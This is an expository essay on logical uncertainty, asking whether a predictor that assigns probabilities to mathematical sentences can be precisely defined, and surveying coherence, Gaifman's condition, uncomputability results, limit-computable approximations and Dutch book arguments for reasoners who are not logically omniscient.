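# Can a Predictor of Mathematical Facts Be Precisely Defined?

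## What a predictor of mathematical facts is asked to do

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone who knows how to compute the digits of pi may not know the ten-thousandth digit, but could find it by calculation alone. A predictor of mathematical facts is a rule that quantifies this uncertainty. It takes a mathematical statement and an amount of computation and returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the statement's probability. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such rules, but they still disagree about whether any of them is right and what would make one right.

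*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and the observer has not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which more thinking can remove without any new observation. Most practical problems involve both. A poker player is empirically uncertain about the opponent's cards and logically uncertain about the odds that follow from the cards in view.

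People readily assign probabilities to mathematical statements they are unsure about. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) observes that most people would give each possible value of the 10^100th digit of pi a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random. Similarly, a mathematician who has not yet tried any divisors of a huge number N can say that it is prime with probability about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

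Conjectures are harder to predict. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap smaller than 70 million occurs infinitely often, and Garrabrant and colleagues recall that the result tempted them to raise their confidence in the conjecture. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), the bound on the gap stood at 246 from 2014 until the summer of 2026, when new results lowered it to 240, then 212, then 186, and the conjecture was still unproved that September. After each of these results, including Zhang's, a good predictor would change the conjecture's probability by a definite amount.

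The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes thin out, was the other stock example in 2016, but it no longer serves as an open problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99%" certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative declared full confidence the day after the release. Maynard's figure is a probability on a mathematical matter, but probably not a purely logical one, because doubt about a machine-checked proof also covers whether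 the software ran properly and whether the statement at the top of the file really is the Riemann hypothesis.

Much of the recent work on predictors comes from agent foundations, a field that tries to describe mathematically how a system should reason and act. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain the field's motive in "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty". A logically uncertain reasoner, they write in the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), could know a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs. An agent is in that position whenever running the program would take too long or would defeat the purpose. In one of their cases, an agent considering whether to modify itself has the full text of its proposed successor and must judge how the successor would behave before letting it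 act. An agent also can't predict its own present program by simulation, since a program that first simulates itself in full never answers. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein therefore list logical uncertainty under "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", next to decision theory. They argue for a theory on grounds of reliability, although people already reason under logical uncertainty without one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that human mathematicians do not seem to find mathematical uncertainty any more troublesome than the empirical kind.

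### Sentences, theories and proofs

A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language with no free variables, so it is either true or false. "Every number is even" is a false sentence, while "x is even" is not a sentence, because its truth depends on x. A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences in the list by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. A theory *refutes* a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation, and it is *consistent* if it never both proves and refutes the same sentence.

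The standard example is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. They govern addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Numbers can encode programs, so a sentence of PA can express "this program, given the input 7, outputs 0" or any claim about a particular digit of pi. If a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does.

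Some sentences are *undecided*, meaning the theory neither proves nor refutes them. This is different from nobody having found a proof or refutation yet, because none exists in the theory. A *completion* of a theory is a consistent extension that proves or refutes every sentence. A theory with undecided sentences has many completions, which agree on all the theorems but disagree about the undecided sentences.

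One can search for proofs mechanically by writing out every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. This is hopeless in practice, because an alphabet of fifteen symbols gives more than 10^117 strings of a hundred characters. Computer scientists call a computation feasible if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of size 100, a program whose running time grows as the cube needs about a million steps. This standard is crude, since the hundredth power also counts as polynomial, but exhaustive proof search takes far longer than polynomial time.

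### Proved by a given date, provable, or true

The number a predictor assigns to a sentence could be a forecast of whether the sentence will be proved by some date, whether it is provable at all, or whether it is true. These questions can have different answers, so a definition of the predictor must specify which one the number forecasts.

To make the date exact, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program, called a *deductive process*, that publishes theorems on a schedule. On day n it might publish every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. We can then always find out whether a sentence or its negation appears by day 1,000 by waiting until that day. A forecast is useful only if making it takes less time than waiting.

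Without a deadline, the search is no longer guaranteed to end. It will eventually find a proof if PA proves the sentence, but otherwise it may run forever, and while it runs it looks no different from a search that is about to succeed. No program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it.

A sentence about the whole numbers is true if it holds of them, whether or not anyone can prove it. For claims about the digits of pi, truth and provability in PA coincide, because PA proves the true claims and refutes the false ones. But they differ in general. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that if a consistent theory contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its theorems, then there is a true sentence about the whole numbers that the theory does not prove.

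Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "no number encodes a PA proof of G". Suppose PA proved G. Then some number would encode the proof. PA could verify this by a finite calculation, so it would also refute G and be inconsistent. Hence, if PA is consistent, it has no proof of G, which means that G is true. PA doesn't refute G either, because its axioms are true of the whole numbers and true axioms have only true consequences. G is therefore undecided in PA. Adding G as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, since the enlarged theory has an unprovable truth of its own.

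A perfect forecaster of proofs gives both G and its negation probability 0 on every day, while a perfect forecaster of truth gives G probability 1 and its negation 0. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and forecasts of proof do not, so anyone who wants numbers that behave like probabilities has a reason to prefer forecasts of truth. But nobody can score a forecast of whether G is true, because no PA proof will ever settle a bet on it, and PA gives no grounds for choosing between the completions that contain G and those that contain its negation.

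If PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence, what we can infer about its truth depends on its form. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, a finite check would confirm this, and PA would refute the conjecture. So if PA leaves it undecided, it is true. The twin prime conjecture is the claim that there is a pair of twin primes above every number. Checking finitely many numbers could neither prove nor refute this, so the conjecture could be false even if PA leaves it undecided.

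### Why the axioms of probability leave no room for doubt

Garrabrant and colleagues show in a few lines why the obvious plan, applying ordinary probability theory to sentences, fails. Let S be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose S is true.

1. If S is true, then "1+1=2" implies S. In logic, anything implies a true sentence, and here PA can prove the implication, because it can prove S.
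2. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Every case in which A holds is one in which B holds, so B cannot be the less probable of the two.
3. Therefore Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(S).
4. Pr(1+1=2) = 1, and so Pr(S) = 1.

If S is false, the same steps applied to its negation give Pr(S) = 0. Either way, the sensible-looking answer of 1/10 breaks the rules. This is because the axiom used in the second step applies to everything A implies, whether or not the reasoner has noticed the implication. A reasoner who obeys it must already be certain of every logical consequence of what they believe, which is called *logical omniscience*. Almost all formal theories of intelligence assume this, according to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). If the Riemann hypothesis has a correct proof, for example, anyone who accepted the axioms behind that proof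 should have been certain of the hypothesis in 1859, when Bernhard Riemann proposed it.

Predicting which sentences will be proved by a given date does not avoid the difficulty. "PA has a proof of S with at most 1,000 characters" is a sentence that a finite search would settle, so the derivation applies to it unchanged. The derivation does not apply to sentences that PA leaves undecided. The axioms allow these any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and Yuan describes the result as uncertainty about which of the structures satisfying PA is the "true" natural numbers. Ordinary probability theory therefore allows uncertainty about G, which no proof in PA could settle, but not about a digit of pi that an hour's calculation would settle.

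I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and philosophers have since suggested that the rule Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) should apply only once someone has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what the probabilities should be before then, which was the original question.

### Three senses of "precise definition"

Whether a predictor can be precisely defined depends on what counts as a predictor, and proposals in this field use the word for three different things.

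A definition may be a *mathematically specified function*, which assigns one number to every sentence, whether or not anyone can calculate that number. One such function gives 1 to every sentence that is true of the whole numbers and 0 to every other sentence. No algorithm computes this function, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic can express it, so defining it requires a stronger theory.

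A definition may instead be an *algorithm*, which is easy to write if nothing more is required. For example, an algorithm could search all proofs of up to n characters and return 1 for a sentence with a proof, 0 for a sentence with a refutation, and 1/2 for everything else. This is precisely defined, but its answers can be poor. For any realistic n, it assigns probability 1/2 to each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of pi. These probabilities sum to 5, but they should sum to 1 because exactly one of the values is correct.

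A definition may instead be a test that many algorithms might pass. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) first states a criterion, roughly that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from the predictor at limited risk, and then proves separately that some algorithm satisfies it. The proof is necessary because a test may be impossible for any algorithm to pass. Even a test that some algorithm can pass need not determine the probability of any given sentence today. If the test constrains only long-run behaviour, two predictors may both pass and still disagree about the twin prime conjecture for the next million days.

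There is no agreed test for a predictor of mathematical facts. Garrabrant and colleagues write in *Logical Induction* that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, and that researchers have tended to list desirable properties instead. Their own list has seventeen properties drawn from earlier literature, and no predictor can have them all. For example, the method should be computable, avoid getting stuck at certainty without proof, and run efficiently enough to use.

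## Coherent probabilities and why no algorithm computes them

Ordinary probability theory can assign undecided sentences probabilities between 0 and 1. Logicians have studied such probabilities since the 1950s. They require the probabilities to be *coherent*, and most later definitions of a predictor either keep or relax this requirement.

Fix a theory T, such as PA, and let Pr assign a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence in T's language. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call Pr coherent if it meets two conditions:

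1. If T proves A, then Pr(A) = 1.
2. If T proves that A and B are not both true, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

The familiar rules follow from these. A and not-A are never both true, and "A or not-A" is a theorem, so Pr(A) + Pr(not-A) = 1. If T proves that A implies B, then T proves that A and not-B are not both true. Hence Pr(A) + Pr(not-B) is the probability of "A or not-B", which cannot exceed 1. Since Pr(not-B) = 1 − Pr(B), this gives Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), the rule that excluded a probability of 1/10 for a digit of pi.

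Rudolf Carnap started the programme of assigning probabilities to formal sentences, but his language had only a list of names and a few one-place predicates such as "is red", with no way to say "every" or "some". *Inductive Coherence* dates the study of probabilities in full mathematical logic to a 1955 paper by Jerzy Łoś, but *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), by Haim Gaifman and Snir, credits the idea to Gaifman and describes Łoś's proposal as a later variant. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work in 1966 to languages with infinitely long sentences.

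### A distribution over completions

If a completion of T is chosen at random and Pr(A) is the chance that it contains A, then Pr is coherent. Every completion contains all the theorems, so theorems get probability 1. If T proves A and B incompatible, no completion contains both, so the completions containing "A or B" divide into those with A and those with B, and Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B). Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, proved the converse, that every coherent assignment arises in this way from some distribution over completions.

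A small theory illustrates the correspondence. Its language can express only two independent facts, A and B, and combinations of them, and its axioms settle neither. The theory then has four completions, and we can give them any weights that sum to 1.

| The completion contains | Weight |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 |
| A and not-B | 0.2 |
| not-A and B | 0.1 |
| not-A and not-B | 0.3 |

The probability of a sentence is the sum of the weights of the completions that contain it. So Pr(A) = 0.6, Pr(B) = 0.5 and Pr(A or B) = 0.7. "A implies B" fails only in the second completion, so its probability is 0.8. A coherent assignment also determines the weights, since the first weight is Pr(A and B), the second is Pr(A and not-B), and so on. No weights produce an incoherent assignment. For example, each of the values Pr(A) = 0.6, Pr(B) = 0.5 and Pr(A and B) = 0.05 is possible on its own, but together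 they would make Pr(A or B) equal to 1.05.

The table also shows how such a predictor learns. Adding A as an axiom rules out the last two completions. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 then raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

PA has infinitely many completions, and a distribution may give each one weight zero, just as a dart has no chance of hitting an exact point but a definite chance of hitting a region. The distribution therefore assigns weights to sets of completions, and Pr(A) is the weight of the set of completions that contain A. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that coherent probabilities always determine such a distribution. The main step is to check that if A₁, A₂, A₃, … are ever stronger sentences and no completion contains them all, their probabilities approach 0. In that case PA is inconsistent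 with the whole sequence. A proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many of the sentences, so PA already refutes one of them, and coherence gives that sentence and all later ones probability 0. A standard theorem of measure theory then completes the proof.

The distribution has to be over completions, not sentences. The probabilities in a distribution over sentences only have to sum to 1, so it could assign probability 1 to "x and not-x", as the online *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* points out.

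### Why no algorithm computes a coherent assignment

An assignment is *computable* if some program, given any sentence and any margin of error, always halts and returns the sentence's probability to within that margin. No coherent assignment over PA is computable.

Mercier and colleagues prove this by using the program to build a completion of PA. The fact that no program can recognise theorems is not enough for a proof, because a coherent assignment may also give probability 1 to some undecided sentences, and a program that computed it need not distinguish these from theorems.

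1. Suppose a program computes a coherent assignment Pr. List all the sentences of arithmetic in order, which a second program can do.
2. Go through the sentences one by one, accepting either the sentence or its negation each time. Do this so that the conjunction of everything accepted so far, call it C, always has positive probability.
3. When the next sentence S comes up, "C and S" and "C and not-S" exclude each other, and one of them holds exactly when C does. Their probabilities therefore add up to Pr(C), which is positive, so at least one of them is positive.
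4. Compute both probabilities to smaller and smaller margins until one of the estimates is larger than its margin. That probability is certainly positive, so accept the corresponding option. This search always ends. It never has to establish that a probability is exactly zero, which no finite number of estimates could do.
5. Continue for ever. The accepted sentences settle everything. They include every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the search never accepts it. They are also consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and PA cannot refute a conjunction that has positive probability.

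We can picture this as a walk through a tree where each fork settles one more sentence and divides the remaining weight between two branches. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) uses such trees to characterise probability assignments for a richer logic.

The steps yield a computable completion of PA, meaning that some program X decides, for every sentence, whether the completion contains it. No such program exists. If X existed, we could use a standard trick to write a program D that has access to its own text and runs X on the sentence "D outputs 0". D outputs 1 if the completion contains this sentence, and 0 otherwise. Either way D halts, and PA proves the correct output of any program that halts. So if the completion contains "D outputs 0", then D outputs 1, PA refutes the sentence, and the completion is inconsistent. If the completion contains the negation instead,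 then D outputs 0, PA proves the sentence, and the completion is again inconsistent.

A weaker theory would not help much. Robinson arithmetic is a small fragment of PA without induction, and *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) states that every consistent extension of it whose theorems a program can list is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls such theories "essentially incomplete", because adding axioms that a program can list never completes them.

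An algorithm also can't come close to coherence for all sentences by giving theorems high probabilities and refutable sentences low ones. Logicians call two sets *computably inseparable* if no program that always halts accepts everything in the first set and nothing in the second. The theorems and the refutable sentences of a very weak arithmetic called R are computably inseparable, a result that *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) traces to work by Raymond Smullyan in 1958. PA proves and refutes everything that R does, so the result carries over to PA. A program that always returned a number, above 1/2 for every theorem of PA and below 1/2 for every refutable sentence, would separate the two sets, so no such program exists.

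### Putnam's two demands and the Gaifman condition

Mercier and colleagues come to the problem from inductive logic, which tries to analyse inductive reasoning by assigning probabilities to sentences. Beginning in a 1956 paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam demanded that the language be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and that the probabilities be in some sense accessible. He thought of an inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine", a computer that extrapolates regularities from data. Mercier and colleagues take the first demand to require at least the language of arithmetic. They measure accessibility by how complicated the definition of the probabilities has to be, and treat computability as the ideal.

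Gaifman and Snir's framework was an important step towards meeting both demands. It adds a few empirical symbols to arithmetic, such as a predicate H, where H(13) means that the 13th toss of a coin came up heads. The possible worlds differ in how the tosses fall but agree on pure mathematics. Every true sentence of arithmetic therefore has probability 1, every false one has probability 0, and only the coin tosses are uncertain.

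Their probabilities also obey a rule about infinitely many cases, which Scott and Krauss named the *Gaifman condition*:

Pr(some number has property F) = the limit, as n grows, of Pr(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)).

For a fair coin, the probability of at least one head in the first n tosses is 1 − 1/2^n. This tends to 1 as n grows, so the condition gives probability 1 to the sentence that heads comes up at some point. The condition seems harmless, and Mercier and colleagues prove that it follows from the other axioms if every possible world contains just the objects 0, 1, 2 and so on.

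Coherence over PA does not imply the Gaifman condition. Some completions of PA contain the negation of Gödel's undecided sentence G, which amounts to "some number encodes a PA proof of G". They also contain "0 does not encode one", "1 does not encode one" and so on for every particular number, because PA proves each of these. Such a completion is consistent but describes a structure with elements besides the ordinary whole numbers. If these completions together have weight 0.3, then "some number encodes a PA proof of G" has probability 0.3, but the probability that at least one number in any given finite list encodes such a proof is 0, which violates the Gaifman condition.

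Adding the condition to coherence over PA removes all uncertainty, even about sentences that PA does not decide. Mercier and colleagues prove that the resulting assignment gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Their proof starts with simple sentences and proceeds to more complex ones.

The first case is a sentence of the form "some number has F", where a finite calculation can check whether a given number has F. If the sentence is true, PA can prove it by exhibiting such a number, so its probability is 1. If it is false, PA refutes every finite statement of the form "0 has F, or 1 has F, ..., or n has F". These statements all have probability 0, so the sentence does too, by the Gaifman condition. Goldbach's conjecture is the negation of a sentence of this form, "some number is a counterexample", so it also has probability 1 if true and 0 if false.

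The twin prime conjecture says that for every number m, there is a pair of twin primes above m, which adds one more layer. For any particular m, the claim that such a pair exists has the form just treated, so its probability is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The Gaifman condition, applied to the conjecture's negation, makes the conjecture's probability the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the claim holds for all of 0, 1, …, n. These probabilities are all 1 if the conjecture is true, and they are 0 from some n onwards if it is false. Repeating this step covers sentences with any number of layers.

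This assignment forecasts truth, and Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetic cannot define it. Suppose a formula True(x) held of exactly those numbers that encode true sentences. Gödel's technique would then yield a sentence L equivalent to "True does not hold of the number encoding L". L would be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction, so no such formula exists. But if a formula of arithmetic defined the values of Pr, then "Pr of the sentence encoded by x equals 1" would be such a formula, so arithmetic cannot define Pr either.

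Gaifman and Snir noted this difficulty in a remark. They got around it by calling a probability definable if a formula of arithmetic gives its values on elementary empirical sentences, such as "the first toss is heads and the second is tails". Those values determine all the others. For independent tosses with chance p of heads, a specified sequence of k heads and m tails has probability p^k × (1 − p)^m, which a program can compute if it can compute p. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language, since the definition covers only sentences with hardly any arithmetic. One could extend it to arithmetical sentences with a limited number of layers, because arithmetic can define truth for those. But a computable probability would then cover only sentences in which "every" and "some" range over numbers below a stated bound, and Mercier and colleagues consider this too drastic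 a restriction.

Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give probability 0 to a consistent sentence, because no later evidence can raise that probability. They prove that, even for the empirical part of the language, a probability that avoids dogmatism about wider classes of sentences must have a more complicated definition.

### Probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit

Dropping the Gaifman condition makes coherent assignments definable in arithmetic again. Mercier and colleagues build one from Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that PA can define completions of itself. The construction goes through all sentences in order, adding each one unless PA and the sentences added earlier refute it, in which case it adds the negation. *Godel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015) calls it "almost a classical fact" that some completion has a definition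 of this low complexity.

No program can carry out this construction exactly, because a program can't always distinguish a sentence that has no refutation from one whose refutation is very long. But a program can make guesses and revise them. In round n, it looks only for refutations of at most n characters and accepts every sentence for which it finds none. In later rounds it finds longer refutations and corrects its mistakes. As long as its decisions on the earlier sentences stay the same, its decision on the next one can change only once, from acceptance to rejection. The decisions on the first k sentences therefore change at most 2^k − 1 times, which is 1,023 times for the first ten. So the program eventually settles on the right answer for each sentence, although it can't determine when it has. A function is *limit-computable* if some program's successive guesses approach its values,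 even if there is no computable bound on when they are close.

Assigning probability 1 to the sentences in this completion and 0 to all others is coherent. It is a poor starting point for learning, because evidence cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore average several completions built from different empirical assumptions. If half the weight goes to a completion that assumes "the first toss is heads" and half to one that assumes "the first toss is tails", each result has probability 1/2, and observing the toss changes other probabilities. Similarly, in arithmetic, averaging a completion of PA plus G with a completion of PA plus not-G gives G probability 1/2, and the average is still limit-computable.

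Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent assignment over PA can be approximated by a program whose guesses only rise, or only fall, towards the true probabilities. This requirement is weaker than computability but stronger than limit-computability. With rising guesses, for example, a current guess of 0.3 would guarantee that the probability is at least 0.3, but not show how much higher it is. No such program exists because the earlier procedure for building a completion only needs a way to confirm that a positive probability is positive, and rising lower bounds eventually do that. Falling upper bounds also work, because an upper bound on Pr(not-A) gives a lower bound on Pr(A). Either kind of program would therefore produce a computable completion of PA, and there are none.

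### What a limit is good for

Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit-computable probabilities do not meet Putnam's second demand. After any finite amount of computation, the current guess may be far too high or far too low, and the user can't tell which. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such values, so it has the same defect. They consider the objection that statisticians also rely on methods whose guarantees hold only in the long run. But statisticians usually know something about how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. A coherent assignment over PA can have no computable guarantee of this kind, since that would make the assignment computable. Mercier and colleagues argue that such a function is as useless to finite beings as one that cannot be defined in arithmetic at all.

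*Inductive Coherence* instead treats a coherent assignment Pr as the state of knowledge that a reasoner could reach by thinking forever, after proving everything provable and refuting everything refutable. The reasoner runs an *approximation scheme* rather than computing Pr directly. This is a program that takes a number n and a sentence A and returns a fraction Prₙ(A) between 0 and 1. The scheme approximates Pr if, for every sentence A, Prₙ(A) tends to Pr(A) as n grows. Each estimate takes a finite computation, and only the limit of the estimates has to be coherent.

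In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues likewise ask for a computable method of refining probabilities and, separately, for coherence in the limit. They argue that no good method can ever be entirely finished, because a reasoner can always learn more logical facts by thinking longer. They also cite a precedent for using an uncomputable ideal, the universal semimeasure, which grew out of Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It predicts the next item in a sequence as well as any computable predictor does, up to a constant amount of error. It defines exactly what predicting well means, so people can judge practical methods against it.

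Some probability assignments cannot be computed even in the limit. Every limit-computable function can be defined in arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem no program's guesses converge to the truth for all arithmetical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues reject a prior proposed by Marcus Hutter and co-authors because Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that it has no computable approximation. Without the Gaifman condition, a coherent assignment can have one, as the averaged completions show.

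Mercier and colleagues are nevertheless right that the limit alone gives no guidance at any finite stage, and *Inductive Coherence* makes the same complaint. A scheme with a coherent limit may give a theorem any probability until it finds the proof, and only then switch to 1. For the 10^100th digit of pi, the limit gives 1 to the correct value and 0 to the other nine. The sensible answer of 1/10 can appear only at finite stages, which coherence in the limit does not constrain. The limit matters more for a sentence like G, which no calculation in PA will settle and whose probability in the limit can be 1/2. A limit-computable assignment is therefore a well-defined target for a sequence of estimates, but it provides little basis for judging which estimates are good. It fails as a source of numbers that a scientist could look up, for the reasons that Mercier and colleagues give.

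A coherent predictor over PA can therefore be an exactly defined function, and a program can approach its values, but no algorithm can compute them to a requested precision. Any predictor that always answers in finite time must break some of the rules of coherence. Mercier and colleagues suggest keeping only some of these rules, such as the rule that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B should be certain of B.

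## Degrees of belief for a reasoner who has not finished deducing

Arithmetic determines whether 1,000,001 is prime. Someone who has checked only that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 could reasonably assign a probability of 0.27 to its being prime. About 1 in every 13.8 numbers near a million is prime, and all of those primes are among the 8 in every 30 numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The 0.27 cannot be a chance like that of a coin landing heads, because nothing about 1,000,001 is random.

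Such a number has two common readings. On the *betting* reading, it is the price at which the person would buy or sell a bet, so 27 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if 1,000,001 is prime. On the *evidential* reading, it measures how strongly the person's calculations so far support the sentence. On either reading, the number can change through thinking alone. If the person tries every prime up to 97 and finds no factor, the same rule of thumb raises the probability to about 0.6. Trying the next prime, 101, lowers it to 0, because 101 × 9,901 = 1,000,001.

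The betting reading fails for undecided sentences such as Gödel's G, because no proof would settle a bet on them. The evidential reading still applies to them, but it requires an account of how much a calculation can support a sentence without proving or refuting it. Most of the philosophical work starts from bets because the best-known argument for coherence does.

### The Dutch book argument

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out the argument in a way that exposes its premises:

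1. Someone who gives X probability p should pay any amount below p dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if X is true.
2. If a person's degrees of belief require each of several bets, we may judge those beliefs by the result of all the bets together.
3. It is irrational to make a series of choices when some alternative series would turn out better in every possible world.
4. The possible worlds are the ones that logic allows.

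Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. She should be willing to pay 59 cents for a ticket on each, or $1.18 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay out $1, so she loses 18 cents in every possible world. De Finetti proved that, given the fourth premise, the degrees of belief that avoid every Dutch book are exactly those that obey the axioms.

Now suppose she buys a ticket on "1,000,001 is prime" for 26 cents. 1,000,001 is not prime in any logically possible world, so this one purchase is already a Dutch book. In the rain example, both she and the bookmaker could calculate the bookmaker's profit from the two prices alone, but here the bookmaker has to know the factorisation to tell whether to sell her the ticket or buy it from her. Her loss hardly shows that her beliefs were irrational, because she loses to someone who knows a theorem that she does not,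 just as she would lose to someone who had already seen tomorrow's weather.

Under standard Bayesian theory, a rational person can be ignorant of how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, but not of the smallest prime above one million. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), calls this double standard absurd, since in his view neither kind of ignorance is more irrational than the other.

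In 1998, James Joyce gave an argument based on accuracy instead of money. He argued that degrees of belief are irrational if some alternative would be closer to the truth in every possible world. The argument does not help with logical uncertainty, because it relies on the same premise about possible worlds. A probability of 0 for "1,000,001 is prime" is more accurate than 0.27 in every logically possible world, but the reasoner can't know this until she finds a factor.

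### Coherence with the deductions made so far

In 1950, I. J. Good proposed relaxing the coherence requirement so that a reasoner's probabilities must cohere only with the deductions she has made so far. For example, "1,000,001 is prime" and "1,000,001 is the smallest prime above a million" are provably equivalent. A reasoner who has not noticed this may give them different probabilities, but must make them equal once she notices.

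Garber considers a rule of this kind, which he calls "evolving probability". When the reasoner discovers that H implies E, she must set the probability of E given H to 1, and then adjust her other beliefs to be as coherent as her knowledge of logic allows. He objects that this makes coherence a goal for the end of inquiry, so the theorems of probability theory need not hold for anyone's current beliefs. The rule also gives very little guidance about the adjustment. Suppose the reasoner gives 0.3 to "H and E", 0.2 to "H and not-E" and 0.5 to not-H. After the discovery, "H and not-E" must have probability 0. The rule allows her to move its 0.2 to "H and E", which keeps the probability of H at 0.5, or to not-H, which lowers the probability of H to 0.3. It also allows her to move the 0.2 to "H and E" along with some of the probability of not-H, which makes H more probable than before.

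### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed replacing the logically possible worlds in the fourth premise of the Dutch book argument with *personally possible* ones, roughly those the person does not know to be false. Pettigrew adopts the idea but does not define it in terms of knowledge. For him, a world is personally possible for someone until her observations, calculations or other thinking have ruled it out.

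Pettigrew defends the change by taking rationality to mean doing as well as one can from one's own limited perspective. A guaranteed loss is therefore irrational only if the person is in a position to see that it is guaranteed. If only the actual world counted when we judge a choice, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses the rational choice with the best one. Counting all the worlds that are in fact possible, and no others, is still too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so no possible world separates them, but someone who has never learned this can reasonably bet as if they were two people.

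Some personally possible worlds are logically impossible. Philosophers differ about what an *impossible world* is, but here we can treat it as a set of sentences whose inconsistency the reasoner has not noticed. Pettigrew only requires each world to make every sentence under consideration either true or false.

His example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". At first the reasoner has not examined how the sentences are built, so any combination of truth and falsehood seems possible to her. She then learns what C means, and later that A and B cannot both be true.

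| What the reasoner has learned | Worlds left | What her probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how A, B and C are related | 8 | Nothing, beyond lying between 0 and 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | Pr(C) is at least Pr(A) and at least Pr(B), and at most their sum |
| A and B are not both true | 3 | Pr(C) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) |

Picture the eight worlds as the corners of a cube, with the probabilities of A, B and C as the coordinates of a point. By the general form of de Finetti's theorem, a point avoids a Dutch book exactly when it is a weighted average of the corners that remain possible. While all eight corners remain possible, every point in the cube is allowed, even one with Pr(A) = 0.9 and Pr(C) = 0.1, although A implies C. Removing corners shrinks the allowed region, and removing all the inconsistent ones restores the ordinary axioms.

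A useful theory has to admit some impossible worlds and exclude others. If it admits all of them, the argument no longer constrains anyone's degrees of belief, and excluding all of them again requires the reasoner to be logically omniscient.

No algorithm can always determine whether a world is impossible, so a reasoner cannot discard all the impossible worlds at the start. Huang (2020), in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, works with finite descriptions of "logical worlds", each of which states how a limited number of individuals are related. Some of these descriptions are contradictory and so describe impossible worlds. A simple check of the wording catches some of them. If a contradictory description passes the check, every way of filling in its details fails once the details are fine enough. A reasoner can therefore discard impossible worlds gradually, but no program can calculate in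 advance how much detail is needed to expose a given contradiction. The number of descriptions also grows faster than exponentially with the level of detail.

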